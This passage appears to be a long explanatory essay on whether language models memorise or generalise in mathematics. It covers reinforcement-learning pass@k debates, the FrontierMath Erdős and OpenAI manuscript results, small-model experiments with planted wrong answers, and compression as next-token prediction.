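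One reply to Yue and colleagues is that allowing many attempts rewards lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found sound reasoning in most cases, but they could check only a few. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Xumeng Wen, Zihan Liu and colleagues counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. On AIME problems, the trained model then stayed ahead even at large k. Their grader was another language model, so the result depends on how well it detects bad reasoning.

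Others argue that the training was too short. For *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some puzzles that the starting model had failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, but on some mathematics tasks the trained model could solve a narrower range of problems. The starting model had already learned from R1's solutions, so the experiment did not test a pure base model.

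The most direct reply comes from an artificial task in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. Lifan Yuan, Weize Chen and colleagues taught a model a set of functions that alter strings of letters, with meaningless names so that the model could not have seen them before. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the result of another. Afterwards the model could also solve problems that chain more functions than any in its training, which it could not do when trained on single functions alone. Training it to copy correct solutions to the same two-function problems did not have this effect.

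Both sides may be right about different cases. A reward for final answers gives a model nothing to learn from if it never succeeds. But if the model gets a difficult step right once in a thousand attempts, training can make that step routine, and the model can then find longer solutions that depend on it. Whether this counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, because the model is combining existing skills in a new order. A clearer test would compare the base and trained models on problems that require Lean proofs, where a lucky final answer gets no credit. Outsiders can't do this for GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI has not released its base model.

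### Problems with no published answer

If a problem really is open, a model has no solution to recall, which rules out the simplest form of memorisation. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes the retreat that followed. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, had missed.

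A year later, Bloom helped build a stricter test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). It used 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, each important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It could use mathematical software and a stored library of 476,000 papers, but not the internet. A separate program checked that each proof addressed the exact statement and made no extra assumptions.

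GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets. It solved the same two problems every time, in six of six and four of four attempts, so luck is a poor explanation for its lead on them.

The extra attempts also solved three other problems, two of which the model solved only once in three attempts. A single run, like pass@1, understates what the model can sometimes do. But the total cost exceeded $220,000, and all 172 completed attempts at 56 of the remaining problems failed.

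The Lean requirement probably lowers the score too. An OpenAI model had earlier disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in 18 pages. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the Lean version came to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to derive a deep result that the original proof could cite.

### How old techniques can solve a new problem

One of the five solutions is an example of what recombination can look like. The Erdős–Sós conjecture, from 1962, is about graphs. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some pairs, and a tree is a connected graph with no closed loops. The conjecture is that a graph with n vertices and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k vertices. For k = 3, a graph with more than n/2 edges must have two edges that share a vertex.

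GPT-6 Astra's proof lists all orderings of the vertices and, in each, marks every later vertex that has an edge to the first one. With m edges, the total number of marks is 2m(n − 1)!. An argument by induction shows that the total is also at most

C(T) + (k − 2)n!

where C(T) is zero if the graph contains no copy of the tree T. In that case 2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, which simplifies to m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. So a graph with more edges must contain the tree.

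Counting one thing in two ways and arguing by induction are both textbook techniques, but in more than 60 years nobody had found the right thing to count. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant", and they warn that a famous problem may be solved by a small change to known methods. They think experts will need some time to compare one of the other solutions, about how many edges a graph can have before it must contain a given smaller graph, with earlier work.

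Such a proof is hard to explain as recall of an answer or of a single worked example. For another problem, the model produced three apparently distinct proofs, which makes it even less likely that it was recalling one stored argument. The results are compatible with a model that has learned thousands of techniques from papers and tries combinations of them until Lean accepts a proof. This would be generalisation, but it doesn't require inventing a new kind of mathematics.

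### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a much larger set of results, 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, from a model it had not made public. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The claimed full solutions number about 234, or 6% of the problems posed. Only a fifth of the 372 results are counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by searching through cases. Most of the others are proofs of general statements.

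About 42% of the main results, or some 156, come with a complete Lean proof, and human readers have to check the rest. Leech and colleagues noted that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the share with Lean proofs was still about 42% in late November. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the first withdrawals to a sign error in one manuscript that undermined two others. OpenAI repaired 14 more manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

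A Lean proof can be valid without supporting the paper it accompanies. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found a mismatch between the solution's Lean code and its written argument. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, but by a different proof from the written one.

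The 68 Erdős problems are a firmer check, because their Lean statements were public before OpenAI's release. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of them as solved, many by OpenAI's October proofs. None of the models Epoch AI had evaluated had a published training cutoff later than June 2026, so they could not have learned these solutions in training.

The release includes less information about how the model works. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt and one AI agent, using the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation on average. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can run the model. OpenAI also hasn't published the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Comparing them with the ones it solved might show whether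 the model succeeds mainly where known techniques are almost enough.

### Whether mathematics training helps elsewhere

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan, Yuetai Li and colleagues examined more than 20 open models and found that most of those with large gains in mathematics had gained little in other subjects, which suggests that their training had not improved reasoning in general. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics alone, using either reinforcement learning or imitation of written solutions. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over to other subjects, while imitation often made the model worse at them. The difference suggests that the training method matters as much as the subject. It also fits the idea that reinforcement learning changes a model less than imitation does, by making useful habits more frequent.

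How much a model gains from training on other subjects still depends on the subject being tested. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, Zhoujun Cheng, Shibo Hao and colleagues trained models on mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and tables. Training on other subjects readily improved mathematics, programming and science, but logic, simulation and tables improved much only when models were trained on them directly. The team attributes this to the base models' earlier training, which covered the first three subjects heavily and the others less, leaving more existing knowledge for training on other subjects to bring out. On this evidence, better mathematics scores don't guarantee better formal logic, let alone better moral judgement, and *MOREBENCH* found almost no link between moral reasoning and mathematics scores.

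### Why moral answers lack an automatic check

A training program can compare an AIME answer with the correct number and use Lean to check whether a proof is valid. For a moral question, it can compare the verdict with majority opinion, have another model grade the reasons, or test whether the verdict stays the same when irrelevant details change. These checks reward popularity, long lists of considerations, and consistency even in applying a bad principle, rather than being right.

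OpenAI's researchers described a broader form of this difficulty to Scientific American, saying that many future tasks will be loosely specified and hard to judge as correct or not. Formal proof doesn't remove the difficulty. Lean could confirm that if breaking a promise is always wrong, then an act that breaks one is wrong, but it could not determine whether that premise is true.

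## Experiments that separate storing facts from learning rules

Outsiders rarely know what data a large commercial model was trained on, so they can't be sure whether it recalled an answer or worked it out. Some researchers avoid this problem by training small models on data they wrote themselves. They can leave out some cases that a rule covers, which only a model that has learned something like the rule should get right. They can also plant wrong answers that follow no rule, which a model can reproduce only by memorising them. The two tests are scored separately, so the same model could do well on both.

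### Single-digit sums and capital cities

In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained four models from scratch to predict text one character at a time. One training set contained every addition and subtraction of two single-digit numbers except 5+7, 7+5, 5−7 and 7−5, which left 196 of the 200 expressions. The other contained 50 statements of the form "Capital of X is Y". No rule gives a country's capital from its name, so a model has to memorise each one. They also trained each model on both sets together. They tested each withheld expression ten times, for 40 attempts in all.

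| Parameters | Additions correct (%) | Withheld expressions correct, of 40 | Capitals correct (%) | Trained on both: additions (%) | Trained on both: capitals (%) | Trained on both: withheld, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 100 | 40 | 8.2 | 31.2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 5,260 | 98 | 0 | 100 | 95.0 | 87.6 | 0 |
| 19,940 | 98 | 0 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 0 |
| 10.63 million | 98 | 0 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 0 |

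Two of the 100 additions were withheld from training, so a model that scored 98% solved every addition it had seen and neither of the withheld ones. The result for subtraction was the same. The smallest model solved the withheld expressions but learned hardly any capitals, while the three larger models learned the capitals but did not solve the withheld expressions. When the models were trained on both sets together, none solved a withheld expression.

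Barron and White conclude that a model with little capacity has to find the structure in its data, while a larger one can store the pairs without finding it. They also trained the largest model for 1.5 million steps, 50 times as long as before, to see whether it would generalise late, but it still got none of the 40 right. Researchers have seen such late generalisation, called grokking, in other small arithmetic models.

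The smallest model learned only a narrow skill. On problems with numbers up to 19, it solved 0% of additions and 4.75% of subtractions. These scores are weaker evidence against the model than they seem, because the training data never put a two-digit number to the left of the equals sign, so the model had no chance to learn what one means there.

### How far the tiny models are a guide

The experiment's main weakness is that the training data covered 98% of the table. Once a model has stored the 196 answers, learning a rule would not improve its performance on the training data. The training text of real language models, by contrast, contains only a tiny fraction of all possible sums. Four withheld expressions are also a very small test, especially since 5+7 and 7+5 have the same answer.

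The evidence for the smallest model's success is weaker than the evidence for the larger models' failure. Barron and White scored each model every 250 steps, counting the withheld expressions towards the score, and reported the best of about 120 results. The smallest model reached 100% several times during training, but nobody could have identified those moments without knowing the answers to the withheld expressions. The larger models had the same advantage and still scored zero. The 5,260-parameter model got a couple of withheld additions right early on, but got them wrong again within 5,000 steps.

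The largest model also had six layers (successive stages of computation), while the others had one, and its learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, was 1,000 times lower. The learning rate can't explain the whole pattern, though, because the two middle models also failed, and they had the same rate as the smallest.

The joint training is harder to interpret because the models read 24 characters at a time, up from nine on sums alone, and trained on smaller batches of text. Training on sums alone with the new settings would have shown whether adding the capitals hurt performance. The smallest model got fewer than a third of the additions right, even though it had seen nearly all of them in training, so it was too small or too little trained for either task.

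### Wrong answers planted among right ones

Other small models have memorised and generalised at once. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained models on 40,000 additions of two four-digit numbers, 5% of which had wrong answers planted in them. The correct answer to 3012 + 2473 is 5485, for example, but the training data might give 7143. Every digit of a planted answer differs from the matching digit of the correct answer, so a half-finished addition can't produce it. By the end of training, the models reproduced nearly all the planted answers and solved nearly all of 10,000 new sums. The training set covered 0.25% of the 16 million possible pairs, so the models can't have stored the answers to the new sums.

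The models learned to add before they learned the planted wrong answers. After about 4,000 training steps, they gave the correct answer to almost every sum that had a planted answer, although the correct answers to those sums appeared nowhere in the data. They started switching to the planted answers only after about 5,000 steps.

Du and colleagues applied the model's last step, which turns its internal numbers into a prediction, to earlier layers and looked at the first digit of the answer. The main model had four layers. After the third, its top prediction was the correct digit on about 50% of the sums with planted answers and the planted digit on about 10%, which is about the rate expected from guessing among eight possible digits. After the fourth, it predicted the correct digit on close to 0% of these sums and the planted digit on close to 100%. The network had often computed the correct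 digit and then overwritten it. When the researchers supplied the correct first digit, the model almost always completed the rest of the correct sum.

A second task tested whether the memorised answers depend on the rule. It used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which a model can answer by first identifying Adam's mentor. The model could reproduce a planted wrong answer without that step, by linking the answer directly to the question. Yet when the researchers erased the mentor's identity partway through the computation, the model became worse at reproducing planted answers, though its accuracy on new questions fell more. Memorisation therefore relied on the intermediate results of reasoning and was not separate from it.

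Du and colleagues also report that most of the connections needed for correct answers are among those needed for planted ones. For addition this is weak evidence, because the connections needed for planted answers make up so much of the network that they would include most other sets anyway.

In these experiments, a model's size did not limit it to one of the two abilities. Wider models memorised better, and the two-step questions needed a deeper model than addition did. The team also trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters from scratch on the same sums, using the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. It also produced a correct answer in earlier layers and a planted one in later layers, although it had nearly 50 times as many parameters as the largest model in *Too Big to Think*.

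Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, planted far more wrong answers, up to 80% of the training set. Their networks do arithmetic instead of predicting text. They take two numbers from 0 to 112 and choose one of 113 answers, adding as if on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The networks trained on half of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each had a single hidden layer of between 17 and 4,097 neurons, which are units that add up their inputs and pass on a result.

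As the networks grew, their accuracy on new pairs first fell and then rose, a pattern called double descent. Accuracy was lowest when a network was just large enough to fit all its training answers, right and wrong. Beyond that size, larger networks generally did better if the training settings suited them. *Too Big to Think* found no such pattern. Double descent alone doesn't explain the difference, because the largest model in that paper was well past the size needed to fit all its training answers. A more likely explanation is that Liu and Lu kept half of the table out of training, while *Too Big to Think* kept out 2%.

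When 80% of the training answers were wrong, the networks did badly on new pairs of numbers. But when Liu and Lu filtered the weights to keep only a part they expected to contain the rule, accuracy became nearly perfect. The networks could still learn the rule because the wrong answers were scattered. Correct addition fits 20% of the training answers, while any other simple pattern, such as always being one too high, fits only about 0.7% (80% divided among 112 possible wrong answers). Selecting whole neurons to keep worked much less well than filtering, which suggests that the same neurons are used for both memorised answers and the rule.

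The two studies differ on whether memorisation or generalisation comes first. Liu and Lu found that their networks fitted wrong answers slightly faster than right ones at the very start, which they connect with using every training example at each step. In cases of grokking, memorisation comes long before generalisation. The order seems to depend on how researchers train the network.

A model that recalls the answer to a mathematics problem may also have learned the method. Du and colleagues suggest that when a small change to the question makes recall fail, the model gives the method's result instead. This can't be true of every model, because MetaMath-13B lost most of its correct answers on training problems after simple edits and evidently had no working method for those problems. Planted errors are also an unusual kind of contamination. A leaked exam answer is normally correct, so memory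 and method agree and training never has to favour one over the other.

### New facts in existing language models

Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, applied this kind of control to real language models. They continued training partly trained Pythia models (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 models (1 and 7 billion) on ordinary text mixed with sentences about eight invented things. The names and properties are nonsense words, so they can't have appeared in the models' earlier training data.

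The eight things form a family tree that does not appear in the text. Things in the same pair share six properties, while things in opposite halves of the tree share two. The test resembles the guess people make when they hear that robins have a certain bone. They expect sparrows to have it too, but are less sure about whales.

In one example, the training text includes "bisder chubbles bragely". Bisder is paired with ruper, but the text never applies "bragely" to ruper. Six control words each describe one thing outside the pair. The researchers then measure

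induction advantage = log P("bragely" | "ruper chubbles") − average of log P(control word | "ruper chubbles")

If the model gives "bragely" a probability of 2% and each control word 0.5%, the advantage is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. A model that had only stored the sentences would give "bragely" about the same probability as the control words, so the advantage would be about zero. The advantage was clearly positive in the two models the team studied most closely, but it vanished when the team left out the shared properties.

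Models of all sizes received the same new sentences. Larger Pythia models memorised them faster but developed a smaller induction advantage, both in the first 1,000 steps and by the end of the new material. The advantage was also smaller in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo than in the 1-billion one. This kind of generalisation therefore weakened with more parameters, but it improved when models had trained on more ordinary tokens beforehand. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a larger model can store each fact quickly, which reduces the need to group things into categories.

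This is the best evidence that something like the trade-off in *Too Big to Think* occurs in real language models. Some of the effect may come from the training settings, since each model size kept the learning rate of its original run. Developers usually give larger models more data, and Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge that those models may need more exposure before they form categories.

A smaller advantage is also not clearly worse. The new sentences appeared in every batch for 5,000 steps and always applied "bragely" to bisder, never to ruper, while the six shared properties always appeared with both. A careful reader would eventually conclude that "bragely" is special to bisder, whereas someone who hears once about robins has no such evidence. The larger models may therefore have generalised less because they learned the exact pattern of the data better. Showing the new property only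 a few times would reduce this problem, but in the team's early trials with fewer repetitions, the models failed to learn even the stated facts.

### Two studies that disagree about size

Researchers can't control the training data of existing models in this way, but they can compare tasks that seem to need knowledge with tasks that seem to need a procedure. Two 2025 studies did so and reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

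Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, had 15 models answer MMLU questions in two ways, with a single letter and after written reasoning. They used accuracy on the single-letter answers as their measure of knowledge, and the change in accuracy after written reasoning as their measure of reasoning. As Meta's Llama 3 grew from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, its single-letter accuracy rose from 35.1% to 81.1%, while the gain from written reasoning rose only from 0.1 to 1.3 points. They concluded that increasing model size improves knowledge more than reasoning.

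*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) tested Pythia and OPT. On 250 mathematics questions from MMLU, accuracy stayed between 19% and 20% as OPT grew from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Accuracy on multi-digit arithmetic rose from 2.4% to 31%. Marín concludes that larger models stop improving at knowledge but continue to improve at procedures.

Much of the conflict comes from how the two studies label tasks. Marín treats MMLU mathematics as a test of knowledge, but Yang and colleagues found that written reasoning helped most in mathematics, by 19 points on average. They count any sum that a model can do without written reasoning as knowledge. Llama 3's score for immediate answers in Elementary Mathematics rose from 28% to 78%, which they attribute to better retrieval, although the model may have been calculating. Marín doesn't describe the prompts, but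 if the models answered immediately, then by Yang and colleagues' definition both of Marín's tasks measured knowledge rather than reasoning.

OPT and Pythia are also older models that learned only to predict text, while Yang and colleagues used newer models that can follow instructions. The table gives their Llama 3 scores, in per cent, on three subjects that have lagged in other models.

| Parameters | High School Mathematics, letter only | After writing | Formal Logic, letter only | After writing | Moral Scenarios, letter only | After writing |
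|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 22 | 27 | 35 | 23 | 30 | 19 |
| 3 billion | 34 | 61 | 40 | 40 | 32 | 30 |
| 8 billion | 40 | 65 | 44 | 45 | 35 | 43 |
| 70 billion | 56 | 83 | 63 | 67 | 88 | 81 |

The smallest Llama model scored near chance on High School Mathematics, much like OPT, but larger Llama models scored higher. The 8-billion-parameter version reached 40% with about a quarter as many parameters as the largest OPT model. OPT's failure to improve with size is therefore more likely to reflect its training than a limit on what such models can do. Marín leaves open whether other model families would show the same ceiling.

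On Moral Scenarios, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 88% when it answered with a single letter, roughly the human ceiling for the paired format. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 35%. So at least one large model could judge both scenarios and match its judgments to a letter without writing out its reasoning. The two models may also differ in training, so the table doesn't prove that size alone caused the gap.

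Each study also has its own problem. In Marín's, the seven OPT models have suspiciously similar scores, from 19.2% to 20.4%, or 48 to 51 correct answers out of 250. If they had guessed independently, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would typically have been about 18 questions. The models probably gave nearly the same answers, perhaps because most of them chose the same letter almost every time. If so, the test measured their preference for that letter and could not have detected small improvements in mathematics.

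Marín also reports that the loss on these questions fell from 3.1 to 2.1 and says that the models learned to give wrong answers confidently. If the loss uses natural logarithms, however, the geometric mean probability of the correct answer rose from about 4.5% to 12%. Spreading the probability evenly over the four answer letters would give 25% and a loss of 1.39, so the models may only have been learning to answer with a letter.

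The difficulty with Yang and colleagues' measure is that a model with a high quick score has little left to gain. If q is the quick score, r the share of wrong answers that writing corrects, and s the share of right answers that it spoils, then

gain = (1 − q)r − qs

For the largest Llama, r is 38.1% and s is 7.2%, compared with 29.4% and 52.6% for the smallest. The larger model is therefore clearly better at correcting wrong quick answers by writing out its reasoning, and much better at keeping right ones. If the smallest Llama had the largest one's rates and its own quick score of 35.1%, writing would raise its score by 22 points. The largest model gains only 1.3 points because its quick answers were already right on 81% of the questions. Comparing the two models' gains from writing therefore understates how much reasoning improved with size.

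A fairer test would give the same models the same mathematics questions with and without written steps, and score the answers without relying on answer letters. The present results don't support a general rule that size helps knowledge more than procedures, or the reverse.

### Partial rules for addition

A model that adds numbers without writing out the steps has to do the whole calculation inside its layers. Nikankin and colleagues argued that language models do this with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of partial rules. Du and colleagues found similar rules in their addition models and studied how memorisation affected them.

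One neuron in these models became active when the answer to an addition problem was between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. The training data included 3536 + 4028 with the planted answer 6108. The correct answer, 7564, is in the neuron's range. The neuron's activity on this problem fell from 2.07 before the model memorised the planted answer to 0.18 afterwards, while its response to other problems kept roughly the same pattern. Du and colleagues call this an outlier heuristic, because the model had stored an exception by adjusting a rule it already used. When they restored the later layers' activity from before memorisation, the models could no longer reproduce most of the planted answers, but they still solved new addition problems.

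A lookup table has a separate entry for each pair of numbers it has seen and nothing for any other pair. This neuron, by contrast, responds to about six million of the 16 million possible pairs, nearly all of them absent from training. But instead of adding the numbers, it only narrows the first digit of the answer to a few possibilities, and the model needs other neurons to choose among them. Such a neuron doesn't help with numbers in the millions, while the school method works for those too.

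High accuracy alone doesn't show that a model has learned the school method of addition, because partial rules can score almost perfectly too. For example, a rule that predicts the first digit of the sum of two four-digit numbers from their thousands digits alone is right about half the time, since the lower digits carry a 1 in the other half. If the rule also uses the hundreds digits, the carry is in doubt only when those digits add up to 9. This happens in a tenth of cases, and a guess is right in half of them, so accuracy rises to 95%. Adding the tens digits raises it to 99.5%, even though the rule still ignores the last digits.

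A better test uses sums in which a carry runs through every column. For example, 2467 + 1532 is 3999, while 2467 + 1533 is 4000. The questions differ by one in the last digit, but every digit of the answer changes. The school method works equally well on both, but a model that relies on ranges and leading digits should make far more mistakes on such pairs than on ordinary sums.

Networks can also learn something closer to a general method. In the clock arithmetic that Liu and Lu studied, each neuron's weights rise and fall in a wave as the input number goes from 0 to 112. In the simplest version, which has an exact solution, a neuron receives a and b and calculates

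[cos(ka + α) + cos(kb + β)]²

where k sets how fast the wave repeats, and α and β set where it starts. Multiplying out the square gives a term that depends on the sum, cos(k(a + b) + α + β). The neuron's vote for each possible answer c follows another wave, cos(kc + α + β). The product of the two contains cos(k(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum. The other terms cancel when many neurons with different starting points vote together, and waves of different speeds rule out the remaining wrong answers.

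The networks that Liu and Lu trained used a simpler function than the square, so they match this solution only approximately. Liu and Lu's filter keeps only the strongest wave in each neuron. This assumes part of the expected answer, because it forces every neuron into the shape of a wave. But the filter doesn't force the starting points of the three waves to fit together, and they did fit together in the trained networks.

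A single formula of this kind covers all 12,769 pairs, including those the network never saw. It is still less general than the school method, because the network has a separate input for each number from 0 to 112 and no input for 113.

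## Whether mathematical and moral text compresses poorly

The clock-arithmetic networks compressed 12,769 stored answers into one formula. According to the compression account of uneven gains, language models rarely compress mathematical or moral text this way, either because the text is too irregular or because its rules save too little space. Checking this requires a way to measure how much space a rule saves.

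### Why predicting text and compressing it are the same task

Suppose Anna wants to send Ben a passage in as few bits as possible, and both have a copy of the same language model. Anna divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens, in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them. She keeps the part belonging to the actual first token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and so on. If the first token had probability 1/2 and the second 1/8, she is left with an interval of width 1/16, and sending a number inside it takes about four bits. Ben makes the same divisions with his copy of the model and reads off the tokens whose parts contain the number.

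This method is called arithmetic coding. A token of probability p shrinks the interval by a factor of p, so its cost is

−log₂ p bits

and the cost of a passage is the sum over its tokens, plus a bit or two for the whole message. That sum is also the training loss. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) concludes that the usual way of training language models already aims at maximum compression. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) proves the link in both directions, showing that a near-optimal compressor of a suitable kind also yields a nearly accurate next-token predictor.

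### Two meanings of "compresses poorly"

Ben can't decode anything without the model, so a full count includes the length of the program that makes the predictions. For data X and a program P, the total is

length of P + average of −log₂ P(X)

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, take the program that minimises this total among those that run within a set time. They call the program's length the epiplexity of the data and the total's second term its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure a model could learn, and time-bounded entropy measures what stays unpredictable after the model has learned that structure.

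Text can compress poorly because it has high entropy or because it has a lot of structure. A file of randomly generated passwords has high entropy but almost no structure, because the best program for predicting it gives every possible character equal probability. A list of irregular verbs has low entropy, since someone who has learned it can predict every form, but it has a lot of structure because no short rule can replace it.

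How well a model can compress a text also depends on its computing time. A pseudorandom number generator is a short program whose output looks random to anyone without its secret starting value. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer with realistic computing time, such output has nearly maximal entropy and almost no learnable structure. So even when a short rule generates a text, the rule doesn't help a model that can't find it or can't carry it out in the time available.

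### Adding two three-digit numbers

Imagine a file of sums such as "417+256=673", with both numbers drawn at random. There are 900 three-digit numbers and therefore 810,000 ordered pairs, so the question carries log₂ 810,000, or about 19.6 bits, that nobody can predict. The answer lies between 200 and 1,998. A model that can't add but knows this range can spread its probability evenly over the 1,799 possibilities, at a cost of 10.8 bits. (It could get down to about 10.5 by learning that middling sums are more common.)

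| | Model that can't add | Model that can add |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 19.6 bits | 19.6 bits |
| Answer | 10.8 bits at most | 0 bits |
| Whole line | 30.4 bits | 19.6 bits |

A full table of answers has 810,000 entries and takes about 8.8 million bits. The school method needs only a table for adding two digits and a possible carry, which has 200 entries with 20 possible results. That takes about 860 bits, plus a few instructions for working from right to left, which makes the method about ten thousand times shorter than the full table.

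The file still compresses badly. An average line has 12.6 characters, including the signs and the line break, so a perfect adder needs about 1.6 bits per byte, compared with 2.4 for a model that can't add. Good models compress ordinary English prose to well under one bit per byte. Random numbers in the questions can therefore be enough to produce a high figure.

A model might still be slow to learn such a short rule. If one of these sums appears in every million training tokens, learning to add lowers the average loss by only about 0.00001 bits per token. Over Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the rule would save about 15 million bits, many thousands of times its own length, so a search for the shortest program would favour it. Training instead adjusts the parameters after each batch of text. Chinchilla's batches had 1.5 to 3 million tokens, so each would contain about two or three of these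 sums among many words that the model could also predict better.

### Bits per byte on The Pile

The Pile is a public collection of text from many sources. Hoffmann and colleagues report how well Gopher and Chinchilla compress 19 parts of it, and the table includes six of them. DM Mathematics consists of school-style problems generated by a program.

| Text | Gopher (bits per byte) | Chinchilla (bits per byte) | Fall | Fall in per cent |
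|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM Mathematics | 1.142 | 1.111 | 0.031 | 2.7 |
| Ubuntu IRC (technical chat) | 1.090 | 1.026 | 0.064 | 5.9 |
| PhilPapers (philosophy papers) | 0.695 | 0.656 | 0.039 | 5.6 |
| Scientific papers | 0.662 | 0.627 | 0.035 | 5.3 |
| Gutenberg (old books) | 0.656 | 0.548 | 0.108 | 16.5 |
| GitHub (computer code) | 0.377 | 0.337 | 0.040 | 10.6 |

DM Mathematics has the highest bits per byte of all 19 parts for both models, and the smallest percentage fall, which seems to support the compression account. But computer code has the lowest bits per byte, so formal content does not in itself make text compress poorly.

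The percentage is misleading if much of the text is random numbers, because better prediction can't reduce the bits needed to encode them. In bits, the fall of 0.031 is the median of the 19. Gutenberg is the unusual case, with the largest fall. Some of that may be memorisation, since Chinchilla was trained on far more text than Gopher and old books exist in many copies. Training on more books doesn't help a model predict freshly drawn numbers.

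A small fall in bits per byte can also reflect a large improvement in answers. In a problem of 50 characters, a fall of 0.031 bits per byte adds up to about 1.6 bits. If all of it came from the answer, the probability of the correct answer would nearly triple. The published averages don't separate questions from answers, so the fall could equally have come from better prediction of the wording. But several mathematics exam scores rose by about eight points between the same two models, which makes it unlikely that Chinchilla had learned almost nothing new about mathematics.

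Chinchilla also used at least 0.074 more bits per byte than necessary on DM Mathematics. Jurassic-1, AI21's 178-billion-parameter model, needed only 1.037 bits per byte, although Chinchilla beat it on nearly every other part of the Pile that Hoffmann and colleagues could compare.

The way a tokeniser splits numbers may make mathematical text harder to compress than necessary. If it keeps 417 whole but splits 4,170 into 41 and 70, the same digits appear in different tokens, and the model has to learn many versions of the rule for carrying. Measuring compression per byte makes models with different tokenisers comparable, but it doesn't remove this problem. Gopher and Chinchilla share about 94% of their tokens, so tokenisation is more likely to explain why both figures are high than why they differ so little.

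### Whether better compression goes with better scores

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, measured how well 31 public models compressed text and compared the results with the models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics. All the models had been trained only to predict text. The study measured compression as the number of bits per character each model needed on recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, which the models were less likely to have seen in training than older text.

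In each of the three areas, the correlation between bits per character and average score was about −0.95, so models that compressed better scored higher, and the relationship was nearly linear. Across all three areas combined, the correlation was −0.93, and scores differed from the fitted line by about 3 percentage points. The models came from different developers and had different designs, tokenisers and training data.

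Text predicted scores better when it resembled the test. Web text predicted mathematics scores much less well than mathematics papers did. When models solved word problems by writing short Python programs, a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted the scores better than either did alone.

On this evidence, models that compress mathematical text better also tend to score higher in mathematics. But the study compares models only within a subject, so it gives no reason to expect lower scores in subjects whose text takes more bits per byte. Technical chat, for example, is almost as hard to predict as DM Mathematics, but people don't take this to mean that models can't follow a chat.

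The near-perfect linear relation also has limits. Huang and colleagues left the three Qwen models out of the mathematics calculation because those models had probably seen test problems in training, and their scores were higher than their compression would predict. The team also chose models that were already competent, and cautions that the relation may not hold for models that have not yet developed an ability. Their sample therefore excludes the flat part of the S-curve, where the puzzling early MMLU results lie. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) questions whether the same relation holds for code, whose strict syntax makes it unlike ordinary language.

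Two models might also save the same number of bits by exploiting different regularities. On a proof, for example, one could save bits by predicting stock phrases such as "it follows that", and another by predicting the next step in the argument. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophical essay, discusses the objection that a program can make a .zip file without understanding the text inside. It replies that compression always reflects sensitivity to some structure, but doesn't by itself show what has been understood.

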